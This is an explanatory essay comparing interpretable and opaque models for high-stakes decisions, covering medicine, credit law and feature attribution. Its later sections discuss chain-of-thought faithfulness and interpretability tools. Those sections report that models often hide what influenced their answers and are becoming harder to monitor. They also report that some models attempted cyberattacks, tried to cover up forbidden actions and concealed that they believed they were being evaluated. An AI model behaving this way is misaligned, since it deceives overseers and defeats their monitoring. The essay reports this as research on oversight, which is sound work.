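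Some developers try to combine the accuracy of an opaque model with interpretability by building a network with a part that people can follow. Grote describes BagNets, which judge small patches of a picture separately and then add up the evidence. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, they performed almost as well as the best ordinary networks. If the vehicle detector worked like this, an engineer could see how much of a score of 0.91 came from patches showing the tube and how much from patches showing snow.

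Another design compares parts of a new picture with typical parts of training pictures. A bird classifier of this kind can show that a head resembles that of a clay-colored sparrow in its training pictures, and it classifies the bird using a weighted sum of such resemblances. Rudin says that these networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes they were derived from. There is less evidence from medicine. Grote discusses a similar network for mammograms, which scored about seven points below radiologists, who had an AUC of 0.91. It is unclear how an unconstrained network would have compared, so we don't know how making the network interpretable affected its accuracy.

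These hybrids are only partly interpretable. An analyst could see that the detector had matched a long shape on a lorry to a launch tube in a training picture, and could disagree. But an ordinary network still computes the resemblance, and the analyst could not follow why it rated the two shapes as similar. Partial interpretability may well still be worth having in a detector, because the analyst would immediately see the fault if the match were with a snowbank.

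### London's case for accuracy

If the more accurate model is opaque, choosing the simpler one may harm someone. The philosopher Alex John London made this argument about medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. London thinks they were right to do so because experience and testing showed that these drugs work.

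Plausible theories have done great harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that cutting away as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that the belief was false. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, though their developers had reason to expect each one to work. When causes are this poorly understood, a model isn't more trustworthy because its workings look medically sensible. London concludes that careful testing should count for more than explanation, and calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance of some offsetting benefit.

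Suppose that 1,000 people in a screening programme have a disease. If an opaque model finds 900 of them and an interpretable one finds 870, with the same number of false alarms, choosing the interpretable model means missing 30 more people. If both find 900, it means missing no more. Rudin considers a rule that would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions only when an interpretable model performs equally well, and London's argument doesn't count against that rule. They disagree mostly about how often opaque models perform better. Neither can settle this in advance for a new problem, so it matters who has to find out. Rudin would make this the responsibility of the organisations that sell or introduce black boxes, and suggests a milder rule requiring them to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. That seems right, because a seller who has never tried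 an interpretable model cannot know whether the opaque one saves more lives.

Grote points out a weakness in the analogy with drugs. A drug that works in a trial with a representative group of patients usually works in the next hospital too, but a model may not, even in the same city, because the next hospital may use different cameras or label its data differently. In Thailand, a model for diabetic eye disease that had outperformed specialists in development could not grade many of one hospital's images because the lighting there was poor. So the 30 extra patients in the example are certain only in places like the one where the model was tested. Interpretable models can also fail in a new hospital, but a doctor has some chance of seeing why they failed.

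### The pneumonia model that got asthma wrong

The best-known argument for interpretable models comes from a large American project that nearly led hospitals to use neural networks for admissions decisions. In the mid-1990s, the project tested whether machine learning could predict a pneumonia patient's risk of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, which is cheaper and, for them, safer. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions.

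The researchers were also testing a less accurate method that produced readable rules. According to one of its rules, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule described the data correctly. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that fewer of them died. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit would have sent these patients home without the care that had lowered their death rate.

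Caruana and colleagues recount that the team reasoned the neural networks must have picked up the same pattern, though nobody could see it in them. The team could have repaired that fault, for instance by retraining the networks without asthmatics, but they could not tell what else needed repair. If pregnant women also received prompt and aggressive treatment, for example, the networks might recommend sending them home too. The team therefore chose logistic regression instead. That model also treated asthma as protective, but they could find the weight responsible and change its sign.

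Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted their additive model to data on 14,199 patients from the same project, and the asthma pattern appeared again. They also found two similar patterns that the original study had not recognised. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both seemed to lower the risk of death. They suspect the same cause, since these patients may get more care and get it earlier.

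Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed any of this. Those hospitals had treated their other asthmatics intensively too, so a low predicted risk would have been accurate for them as well. Caruana notes in his slides that a model gets a high test score for predicting these patterns.

### Whose fault was it?

London's reply is that the model made no mistake. It predicted the risk of death given the care that patients normally received, and for asthmatics that risk really was low. The mistake would have been to use this prediction for a decision that needed a different one. In symbols, the model estimated

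P(death | patient's record, usual care)

whereas the admission decision depends on

P(death | patient's record, sent home).

London recommends stating exactly which decision a model is for, validating it for that decision with real data, and forbidding other uses. The care patients received affected everyone's results, and asthma is only the most obvious example.

This diagnosis is correct, and Caruana accepts most of it. The 2022 slides call the unrepaired model good for health insurers, who want to predict deaths under usual care, but say it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. In an earlier talk, Caruana (2017) concluded that using data for purposes it was not designed for will always be risky.

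But London's rule would have been hard to follow without the readable model. The project aimed to predict risk before admission, and the team had records of real patients and deaths. The difference between the two probabilities is easy to overlook until someone has seen the asthma rule. Reading that rule exposed the problem before anyone was at risk. A trial in which the model decided admissions would also have exposed it, but possibly through the deaths of asthmatics.

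People can sometimes find such errors in an opaque model. With 46 facts per patient, the team could have taken real records, switched asthma from "no" to "yes" and watched the neural network's prediction fall. They could have tested every fact this way in an afternoon, and all 1,035 pairs of facts with more time. This method doesn't work for photographs, which have no list of named facts to switch. An interpretable model doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice the errors either. The 1990s team had chosen an interpretable model and had already caught one such pattern, yet they still missed the ones involving lung disease and chest pain.

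The error is also harder to repair than it looks, because the data contain hardly any asthmatics whom doctors sent home. Suppose the average patient has a risk of 10%, a total of −2.2 on the log-odds scale, and the asthma term subtracts 0.3. An otherwise average asthmatic then has a total of −2.5 and a risk of about 8%. An expert who changes the term to +0.3 raises that risk to about 13%, but the correct term could equally be +1. The edited model is safer than the original, though its figure for asthmatics is an expert's guess. An interpretable model lets people make that guess openly but can't supply the missing evidence, so a hospital might do better to admit every asthmatic and leave them out of the model.

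### Do doctors use readable models better?

A more accurate model helps patients only if doctors act well on its output. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) make this their central reply to London in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*. People often reject an algorithm's advice even after watching it do well, especially when they are experts in the field, have seen it make a mistake or find it opaque. In one study they cite, some pathologists wanted software mainly to point out suspicious regions of an image, and said it did not have to be very accurate because they would judge the regions themselves.

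In the screening example, this could reverse the result. If doctors act on 80% of the opaque model's 900 correct warnings and 90% of the interpretable model's 870, they would treat 720 patients with the opaque model and 783 with the interpretable one, which is 63 more despite its lower accuracy.

Those percentages are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. Hatherley and colleagues give good reasons to think that accuracy alone does not determine which model is better for patients, but they do not show that doctors generally make better decisions with interpretable models. Doctors may also trust a readable model too much. London warns that someone who sees that a model links a fact with survival may treat the fact as a cause and act on it. The asthma rule was readable, but a careless reader could have taken it to mean that asthmatics were in less danger. A team choosing between two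 models should therefore measure what its own staff decide with each, rather than assume that either kind is better.

### Why an error rate does not answer "why me?"

Suppose a bank refuses a loan based on a model's output, and the applicant asks why. The bank replies that 95 of every 100 people refused this way would have failed to repay. Like the detector's success rate, this figure may justify using the model, but it doesn't explain any individual refusal. The applicant still doesn't know whether the bank used somebody else's debts by mistake, whether paying off a credit card would help, or whether the refusal rests on something the bank has no business considering. To contest the decision, the applicant needs to know what counted in their own case.

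The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer's credit standing insufficient. The customer, identified as CK, had a good credit score and wanted to know how the refusal had come about. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided the information the GDPR requires, and in case C-203/22 the Court of Justice had to decide what that information must contain.

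The European Court of Justice ruled in a credit-scoring case in February 2025 that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible. According to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, a detailed account of every step is not enough either, and the information must relate to the individual case. The Court suggests that a company could tell people how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show it to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

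The ruling does not ban opaque models. A bank can rerun a neural network with €1,000 less debt and truthfully report that the answer would have been yes, because the network itself gave that answer. But the words "actually applied" make it risky to rely on a post hoc explanation, which describes a simpler stand-in for the model. Rudin adds that the smallest change that would reverse a decision may differ from person to person, so knowing that change gives an incomplete picture of how the model works.

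Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers some decisions that the GDPR rule may miss, because it also applies when a person makes the decision with the help of a system's output. It applies to most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including credit scoring and recruitment, when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, and the postponement of the high-risk rules may delay its practical effect. Because the duty falls on the user of the system rather than its maker, an employer who buys opaque recruitment software should check before signing that the supplier can provide the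 information a rejected applicant may demand.

American law has required reasons for refusing credit for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, a lender that turns down a consumer must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The reasons must be factors the lender actually considered, though the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In 2022 the federal consumer finance regulator warned lenders that a model's complexity does not excuse them from giving these reasons. A regulator can withdraw such guidance, but the statute itself requires lenders to give reasons.

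An additive model makes this duty easy to meet. Suppose that, compared with the average applicant, late payments take 1.4 points off someone's total and debts take off 0.6, while income adds 0.3. The lender can name late payments and debts as the reasons, and the applicant can check both. The lender can't read such contributions directly from a neural network, so it has to estimate them with a second method and hope the estimates are faithful to the network. Where the law requires true reasons for individual decisions, this is a strong argument for the interpretable model, even if it is somewhat less accurate.

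### Justification instead of explanation

Babic and colleagues think the demand for explanations is misdirected. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which show that the act was right. An appeal court examines whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, not what went on in the judge's mind. They argue that we should treat models the same way and ask whether a decision is justifiable, meaning that there is an acceptable ethical case for how its expected benefits and harms fall on people.

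Their main example is Tom, whom an algorithm has placed low in the queue for a kidney. An approximate account of the algorithm's calculation would not show whether his place was fair. To justify it, the hospital would have to talk about how badly Tom needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, how others in the queue compare, and which facts, such as race, must never count. People have to do this reasoning, and they can do it without seeing inside the algorithm. A perfectly transparent algorithm could also be unjustifiable. Babic and colleagues imagine one that lowers patients' chances if they drive a red sports car.

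They do not want a justification for every output. Justifying each trade by a financial algorithm would make no sense, but patients competing for scarce organs can claim a justification as a right. In cases between these extremes, people might have to apply for one. They think battlefield decisions probably need one too.

This correction is valuable because a decision can be wrong even when the explanation of it is true, but explanation is still necessary. Suppose Tom is ranked 57th because a clerk mistyped his blood test result. The hospital might still find respectable reasons for ranking someone like him 57th, and the error would remain. Babic and colleagues concede in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would matter to an appeal court. A mistyped test result or a hidden proxy for race is the algorithm's equivalent of a bribe, and to discover it someone has to find out what the output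 depended on. Tom needs to know which facts the hospital used, as the Court of Justice requires, and also why it is right to rank patients by those facts. Babic and colleagues still favour simple models for critical decisions where feasible.

### A procedure for choosing

A team can work through the choice in this order, before it commits to a supplier or a design.

1. Write down the decision and the exact quantity it depends on, such as the risk of death if the hospital sends this patient home. If the data record something else, get better data or narrow the decision, because neither kind of model can supply what is missing.
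2. Have people who know the methods build the best interpretable model they can, and compare it with the best opaque one on new cases from the place of use. For tables, try an additive model as well as logistic regression. For pictures, try a hybrid.
3. If the difference in accuracy is too small to change what happens to people, choose the interpretable model and have experts in the subject read it.
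4. If the opaque model is clearly more accurate, let the people who will use the models make trial decisions with each. Keep the opaque model in the running only if its advantage survives, and only if someone has investigated what its outputs depend on.
5. If the decision affects a person who is owed reasons, take a few real refusals and try to write the answer each person would receive. If nobody can write a true and specific one, do not let the opaque model determine such decisions.
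6. Record the results for both models, including the accuracy of the one that lost, so that the risk owner can see what the choice cost.

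## Finding out how much of an opaque model can be explained

Once a team has compared both kinds of model and chosen the opaque one, it has to find out what the model's outputs depend on. People usually begin by estimating how much each input contributed to an output. If the model can write, they may also ask it to explain the output. The most demanding option is to examine the numbers inside the model, which takes specialists and access to the weights. All three methods produce something that looks like an explanation. A good test is whether a reader can then predict outputs they haven't seen, such as what the vehicle detector will report once a net covers the tube.

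### Dividing the credit among the inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in producing one output. The best-known version uses a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing winnings among players who cooperate. A program starts from a baseline in which every input is absent, adds the inputs one at a time, and records how much the output changes as each one arrives. It does this for every possible order. The Shapley value of an input is its average change:

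value of A = average, over all orders, of (output once A arrives − output just before)

The values always add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline, so they look like a complete account.

Two simple hypothetical detectors each take two yes-or-no inputs: whether a picture contains a tube and whether it contains snow. The first reports a launcher only if both inputs are "yes". The second reports one if at least one input is "yes". Both detectors output 1 for a picture with a tube and snow, and 0 for a picture with neither.

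| Order of arrival | "A and B": change from A | "A and B": change from B | "A or B": change from A | "A or B": change from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B, then A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both detectors get the same explanation, which gives half the credit to the tube and half to the snow. Yet if a net covers the tube, the first detector's output falls to 0 while the second's stays at 1. An analyst who knows only this explanation can't tell whether a net would hide a launcher, or whether snow alone would cause a false flag. Running the detector once more, on a snowy picture without the tube, would answer both questions.

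Attribution works better when the inputs add up, as in the earlier snow model, where the total was z = 5t + 3s − 3. For the pipe lorry in the snow, the load contributes 2 and the snow contributes 3, so an analyst would see that the snow raised the score more than the load did. But with an empty summer road as the baseline, snow gets a value of 0 for every launcher the analyst saw in July, because none of those pictures contained snow. The analyst could not have learned from the summer's attributions that snow would raise the score in winter.

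The method also has practical problems. With 46 facts per patient, the pneumonia data allow 2⁴⁶ combinations of present and absent facts, about 70 trillion, so programs estimate the values from a sample of them. The programs also need a way to mark an input as absent. People often grey out part of a picture, but the network was probably never trained on a lorry with a grey square on it, so its output for such a picture may mean little.

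### What heat maps leave out

For pictures, attribution is usually shown as a heat map, which shades the points that matter most. The simplest kind shows how much the score would change if each point became slightly brighter or darker. This can differ greatly from how much the score would change if the object disappeared. In the snow model, a launcher in snow scores 0.993. Weakening the tube by a tenth lowers the score only to 0.989, so a map of small changes would barely shade the tube. Removing the tube lowers the score to 0.50.

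In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues published a set of sanity checks for such maps. They took trained image networks and replaced the weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that reflects the learning ought to change. Maps made from plain gradients (the small changes just described) and from a method called Grad-CAM did change. Maps from guided backpropagation, popular for their crispness, stayed much the same even after the researchers had randomized the upper layers. These maps also looked similar to the output of a program that only traces edges, so an analyst might be convinced by a crisp outline of a launcher that showed little more than where the edges were.

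In 2023 Alexander Binder and colleagues showed that uninformative maps can easily score well on the randomisation check, so passing it proves little. They also found that much of a network's activity keeps its pattern when only the layers above it are random, so even a good map should change only partly. In 2022 Adebayo and another group ran a more practical test by training networks to rely on planted false clues. The explanation methods they tried were ineffective at revealing a clue when the user didn't already know what to look for, especially one that was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some methods also pointed to false clues that a network wasn't using.

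In 2024 Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the trouble with the two simple detectors is general. Their theorem covers attribution methods that meet two conditions. The values must add up to the full difference from the baseline, and the explanation of two models added together must equal the sum of their separate explanations. Shapley values meet both conditions, and so does another popular method, integrated gradients. Now imagine a user who wants to know from the attribution whether a slight increase in some input would raise the output. If the models are as flexible as neural networks, then in the worst case

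(share of "yes" cases the user gets right) + (share of "no" cases the user gets right) ≤ 1

which is no better than tossing a coin. Roughly, this happens because the values also depend on how the model behaves far from the case in question, and a flexible model can behave in many different ways close to that case without changing them.

The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that the attributions for any particular network mislead. But a user can't tell from the attributions alone whether their network is one of the bad cases. Bilodeau and colleagues recommended settling on the exact question first and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. Heat maps can still help an engineer decide which experiments to run. If a map shades the snow, the engineer should edit out the snow and rerun the detector, but a map that leaves the snow unshaded is no reason to skip that experiment.

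### Asking the model for its reasons

Unlike a vehicle detector, a large language model can answer questions, and many now write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Suppose one of them reads the messages about the road and concludes that the vehicle is a launcher, citing the length of its load and the route it took. The messages also include a note from the previous shift that calls the vehicle a launcher. The analyst would like to know whether the note determined the model's conclusion.

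Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by asking the same question with and without a hint. They take the cases where the hint changed the answer and count how often the reasoning mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports a 2025 experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%, with rates that varied by the kind of hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) puts the figure for reasoning models below 20%. In an older experiment, researchers biased models towards wrong answers. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks, and the models still wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

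With rates like these, the lack of any mention of an influence in the written reasoning is only weak evidence that it had no effect. Suppose the earlier shift's note sways the model in 40 of 100 reports, and the written reasoning mentions the note in a quarter of those. Then 10 reports mention the note and 90 don't, but the note swayed the model in 30 of those 90. An analyst who finds no mention of the note can lower the chance that it mattered only from 40% to 33%. They would learn far more by deleting the note and asking the model again.

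The written steps can also be wrong when the answer is right. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes models that made an error in one step of a maths problem and corrected it later without writing the correction down. Someone who checks the steps to decide whether to trust a model's answer could therefore reject a correct answer.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines written reasoning as faithful if the information in the prompt reaches the answer through the written text, and unfaithful if it bypasses the text. One way to check is to rewrite the steps so that they point to a pipe lorry. If the model still answers "launcher", its answer didn't depend on the written steps, however sensible they looked.

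How often a model's written reasoning produces its answer seems to depend on the task. According to research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), the reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't perform the task without it. On other tasks it can be "performative", meaning that the model keeps writing long after its answer is fixed. A user can therefore rely somewhat more on the steps of a long calculation than on the reasons given for a quick judgement, and labelling a vehicle may well be a quick judgement.

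Newer models can do more without writing anything down. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The percentages from 2025 describe models that developers have since replaced, so they aren't reliable estimates for current systems, but the more recent findings give no reason to expect today's models to disclose more.

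### Looking for features and circuits

Researchers can also look inside the model at its activations, which are the outputs of its units and, unlike weights, change with the input. They look for features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to something recognisable, such as snow. They also look for circuits, which are chains in which some features activate others and eventually affect the model's output.

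A single unit, or neuron, often seems to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls a famous one in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features have to overlap. Two neurons could represent three features like this:

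- snow: (1, 0)
- tube: (0, 1)
- camouflage net: (1, 1)

If both neurons output 1, the picture may contain a net, or it may contain snow and a tube.

To separate overlapping features, researchers often train a second model called a sparse autoencoder. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes an autoencoder as an encoder that turns its input into a code and a decoder that rebuilds the input from the code. Training makes the rebuilt version as close to the original as possible. In a sparse autoencoder for activations, the code is a long list of possible features, and a penalty keeps nearly all of them at zero. For the reading (1, 1), the sparse autoencoder would output the net, because one feature incurs a smaller penalty than two. The net is a sensible guess, but it would be wrong if the picture showed a tube in the snow.

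Researchers then examine the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and propose a meaning for it. To test whether the feature matters, they switch it off and see how the output changes. They can also trace which earlier features influence it and which later ones it affects. An engineer who found a snow feature that feeds into the launcher score could predict that switching it off would lower the scores of lorries in winter, then test that prediction. The engineer would also know which part of the network to repair, which a heat map does not show.

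Researchers disagree about how much of a model such work can explain. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, now believes that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. From preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that in about 90% of the cases examined a neuron has one main function, often with minor related ones, and that only 2–4% of cases remain unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI rated about 1.7% of a model's neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

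*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-wrote, gives more detailed numbers for a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the model's neuron activations on each run raised its prediction error (loss) by only 2.9%. In the same study, AI agents experimented on neurons and described each one in words. Given a description, a second model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

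These results are impressive, but random text is an easy comparison, and the descriptions are most precise when a neuron fires strongly. Knowing what each neuron responds to also doesn't explain how thousands of them combine to produce one answer. An engineer could use such descriptions to look for a snow neuron, but a risk owner couldn't learn from them how often the detector will be wrong next winter.

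### Why Anthropic changed course

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into components and describing how they interact. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team's priorities had shifted over the previous year. It now focuses on work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways to describe what a model is doing at different levels of detail.

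One reason for this shift is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Another is that if models write down less of their reasoning, people who monitor them will need some other way to see it. A third is that AI systems, Claude among them, have misbehaved in serious ways, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what led to such actions, and they can't wait for a full theory of the network. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team had made a similar shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular problems, which Smith and colleagues described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

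Neither decision proves that full understanding is impossible, and Cammarata thinks the outlook is much better than most researchers believe. But someone who has to approve a system this year can't count on getting a full explanation while the system is in use.

### Translating activity into words

One of the more promising tools turns activations into ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the language model they want to study. The first copy learns to describe an activation in words, and the second learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone:

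activation h → description → rebuilt activation h′

The pair is trained to minimize ‖h − h′‖², the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. If the second copy can rebuild the activation from the description, the description must contain information about it.

Nothing in this training explicitly rewards a description for being true. If the first copy makes up the detail that the user saw the launcher at dawn, and the second copy ignores the word "dawn", the training doesn't penalize the invention. The descriptions still became more informative during training on all three Claude models the researchers tried. For example, they revealed a user's occupation when the model could have inferred it from the conversation. When Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say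 so. The researchers confirmed these findings with other methods.

However, *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the descriptions make verifiably false claims about the text the model was given, and that training does not reduce the rate. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that training makes the descriptions better for predicting behaviour but also adds more unsupported detail. Chen then had the second copy model the whole range of activations that would fit a description, rather than a single one, which kept the gains in prediction and slowed the growth of invented detail.

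Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the descriptions could reveal hidden knowledge, show that a hint had misled a model, and catch a model quietly making something up. Results on every test improved early in training, but some could get worse with long training. They also extended the method to draw on several layers and text positions at once and to produce fewer false claims.

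A related tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. For example, a model asked for the currency of the country whose capital is Lima may first need to identify Peru, and the lens might show "Peru" in those layers. The lens relies on averages of how small changes inside the model affect what comes later. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping similar activations and discarding groups that gave poor readings, though they ask readers to treat the result as preliminary.

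Even a true description of an activation may only identify what the model represents. If the description mentions the previous shift's note, the model probably represented the note in some form, but the note may not have changed the answer. To find out, someone still has to remove the note and run the model again. Anthropic already uses monitors based on this kind of translation, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a main safeguard. They suit an investigator who has time to check a suspicion better than an analyst who must act within minutes.

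### What better tools would not change

Even with perfect tools, an account of a model with a million neurons can't be both complete and short enough to use. If researchers could describe each neuron correctly in 15 words, reading the descriptions at 250 words a minute would take 1,000 hours, and the reader still wouldn't know how the neurons work together. A summary would be readable, but somebody would have to decide what to leave out, and might omit the one dependence that later turns out to matter.

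Retraining makes the task harder. If an investigation takes three months and developers replace the model every six weeks, the findings are about a version no longer in use. Automation can help, since Tigges and colleagues already leave much of the experimental work to AI agents. But operators unlearn what they knew about the old version more slowly than software can examine the new one.

An armed force can show its own engineers everything about the detector, but it has good security reasons to limit who else sees explanations of it. An enemy with the weights can calculate whether brightening or darkening each point in a picture would lower the launcher score. The same calculation produces the simplest heat maps, so a better explanation of the detector would also be a better guide to fooling it.

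Companies often make a similar argument about trade secrets, or say that people will "game" a system once they know how it works. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, doubt these arguments. They argue that people often overstate the importance of technical opacity, because an organisation can disclose a good deal about even the most opaque model. Much of the secrecy is deliberate. Organisations that make decisions about people act partly on the public's behalf, but they also have their own interests, and secrecy can hide errors, bias or lack of effort.

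Cofone and Strandburg's main point is that disclosure can be partial. A rejected applicant, the public and a competitor want different information and would use it differently. Error rates are a good first thing to disclose. A lender might wrongly refuse 4% of creditworthy applicants in one group and 12% in another, and publishing those two figures wouldn't reveal the formula or give applicants anything to exploit. Under Cofone and Strandburg's proposal, such a gap would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the lender could try to rebut. Even where worries about secrecy or gaming are legitimate, they think regulators can usually require disclosure of the training data's characteristics and the main design choices.

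This argument is convincing for lenders and employers, and it removes the common excuse that a network's error rates can be withheld because nobody can explain the network. The argument needs more care in war, where an enemy who learned that the detector misses launchers at dawn would move them at dawn. The detector's operators need the same information, so the armed forces should record the errors and restrict who can see them.

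Privacy is another reason not everyone can see everything about a model. A hospital would have to open its patients' records to show fully what a medical model learned from. Even a partial explanation can expose patient data. For example, a network may display a similar patch from its training images to explain its reading of a mammogram, and that patch is part of another patient's scan.

But opacity can harm privacy too. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, calls opacity shallow when the people affected don't know what a system does, standard when the experts don't know either, and deep when the experts cannot possibly know what it might do. Müller gives the example of monitoring data from premature babies. Hospitals normally discard most of this data, but researchers analysed it and found early signs of potentially fatal conditions. The discovery saved lives, but nobody could have told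 the parents beforehand what the data would reveal. People can't give informed consent to a use that even the analysts can't foresee, and a better explanation of the finished model would come too late for that consent.

Like Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, Müller thinks people want a justification rather than full transparency. How good the justification has to be depends on what is at stake, and the people who use the system must be able to explain the decisions they base on it.

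### Is a partial explanation worse than none?

Explanations of opaque models will therefore remain partial, and some critics think that partial explanations do harm. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues point out that the usual method fits a second, simpler model to the outputs of the black box. The simpler model can't match the black box perfectly, and the reasons it offers may have nothing to do with what caused the output. A doctor who reads them gets "ersatz understanding", the false impression of understanding the black box better.

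Babic, Gerke and colleagues add that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation, for no reason that even an expert can see. After a mistake, an explanation that only approximates the model may mislead investigators, particularly if the system has several opaque parts that each need their own explanation. Doctors may also turn a simple account into a persuasive story and become overconfident. The researchers would rather regulators ask for well-designed clinical trials than require explanations, and they would also let users request outputs for altered inputs. For decisions about fairness, such as who gets a scarce dialysis machine, they prefer an interpretable model from the start, even if it is somewhat less accurate.

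Defenders of post hoc explanations accept that these explanations do not reproduce a black box's reasoning, and don't claim that they solve the black-box problem. But they argue that an approximate explanation can still improve a doctor's functional understanding, make the doctor and software more accurate together, and help the doctor justify a decision.

The first of these claims is right in principle. If the rule "long load or snow" matches the detector's label on 95 of 100 new pictures, an analyst who knows the rule can predict most of what the detector will do, including the false flags in the first snow. The detector doesn't calculate that rule, but whether the rule is "really" its reason doesn't matter for prediction. The rule does have to be tested on new pictures, as a model would be. The analyst also needs to know about the five exceptions, because if they all come at dawn, the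 rule will fail at dawn, when the analyst most needs it.

Only experiments on doctors can settle whether they become more accurate. The claim about justification is the weakest. A doctor who tells a patient that the software flagged a scan because of a shadow on the left lung is making a statement about the software. If the shadow merely appeared on a heat map, that statement may be false, and the patient can't tell. The doctor would do better to point to the shadow as medical evidence, if it is evidence, and to say how often the software is right about similar scans.

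Babic, Gerke and colleagues accept that researchers can use approximate explanations to generate hypotheses for testing, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. A heat map that shades the snow becomes useful when an engineer removes the snow from 200 pictures and counts how many labels change. If 60 launchers lose their label, the team can add that result to the analyst's instructions, whether or not the heat map accurately reflected how the network works.

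## Establishing a system's purpose, limits and failure modes

A team can write most of the instructions an operator needs without examining the model's internals. The team states which decision the system is for, finds the conditions in which the system works and the ways it fails, and records the results for the operator. The team has to identify the decision first, because the number of errors it can accept depends on that decision.

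### State the purpose as a decision

A usable statement of a system's purpose specifies who decides what, and with what other evidence. "Detects missile launchers" only describes the product. A better statement would be "The analyst uses the score to choose which vehicles to examine first, and can get a view from a second sensor within ten minutes." Here a false alarm uses some sensor time, while a missed launcher may never get a second look, so the team should accept quite a few false alarms to avoid one miss. If the same software chose targets for a weapon, a false alarm could kill a lorry driver, and the same test result might be unacceptable.

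The team then checks that the model predicts the quantity the decision needs. People labelled the training pictures, so the detector estimates

P(a labeller would call this a launcher | picture)

but the analyst needs

P(a real launcher is there now | picture, its age, other reports).

The two differ if the enemy puts out inflatable decoys that fool labellers, or if the launcher has moved since the picture was taken. Testing the detector against more labels would not reveal either problem, because a labeller would make the same mistake. A similar mismatch produced the asthma rule, and it also causes errors when a health programme tries to find its sickest patients by predicting their costs.

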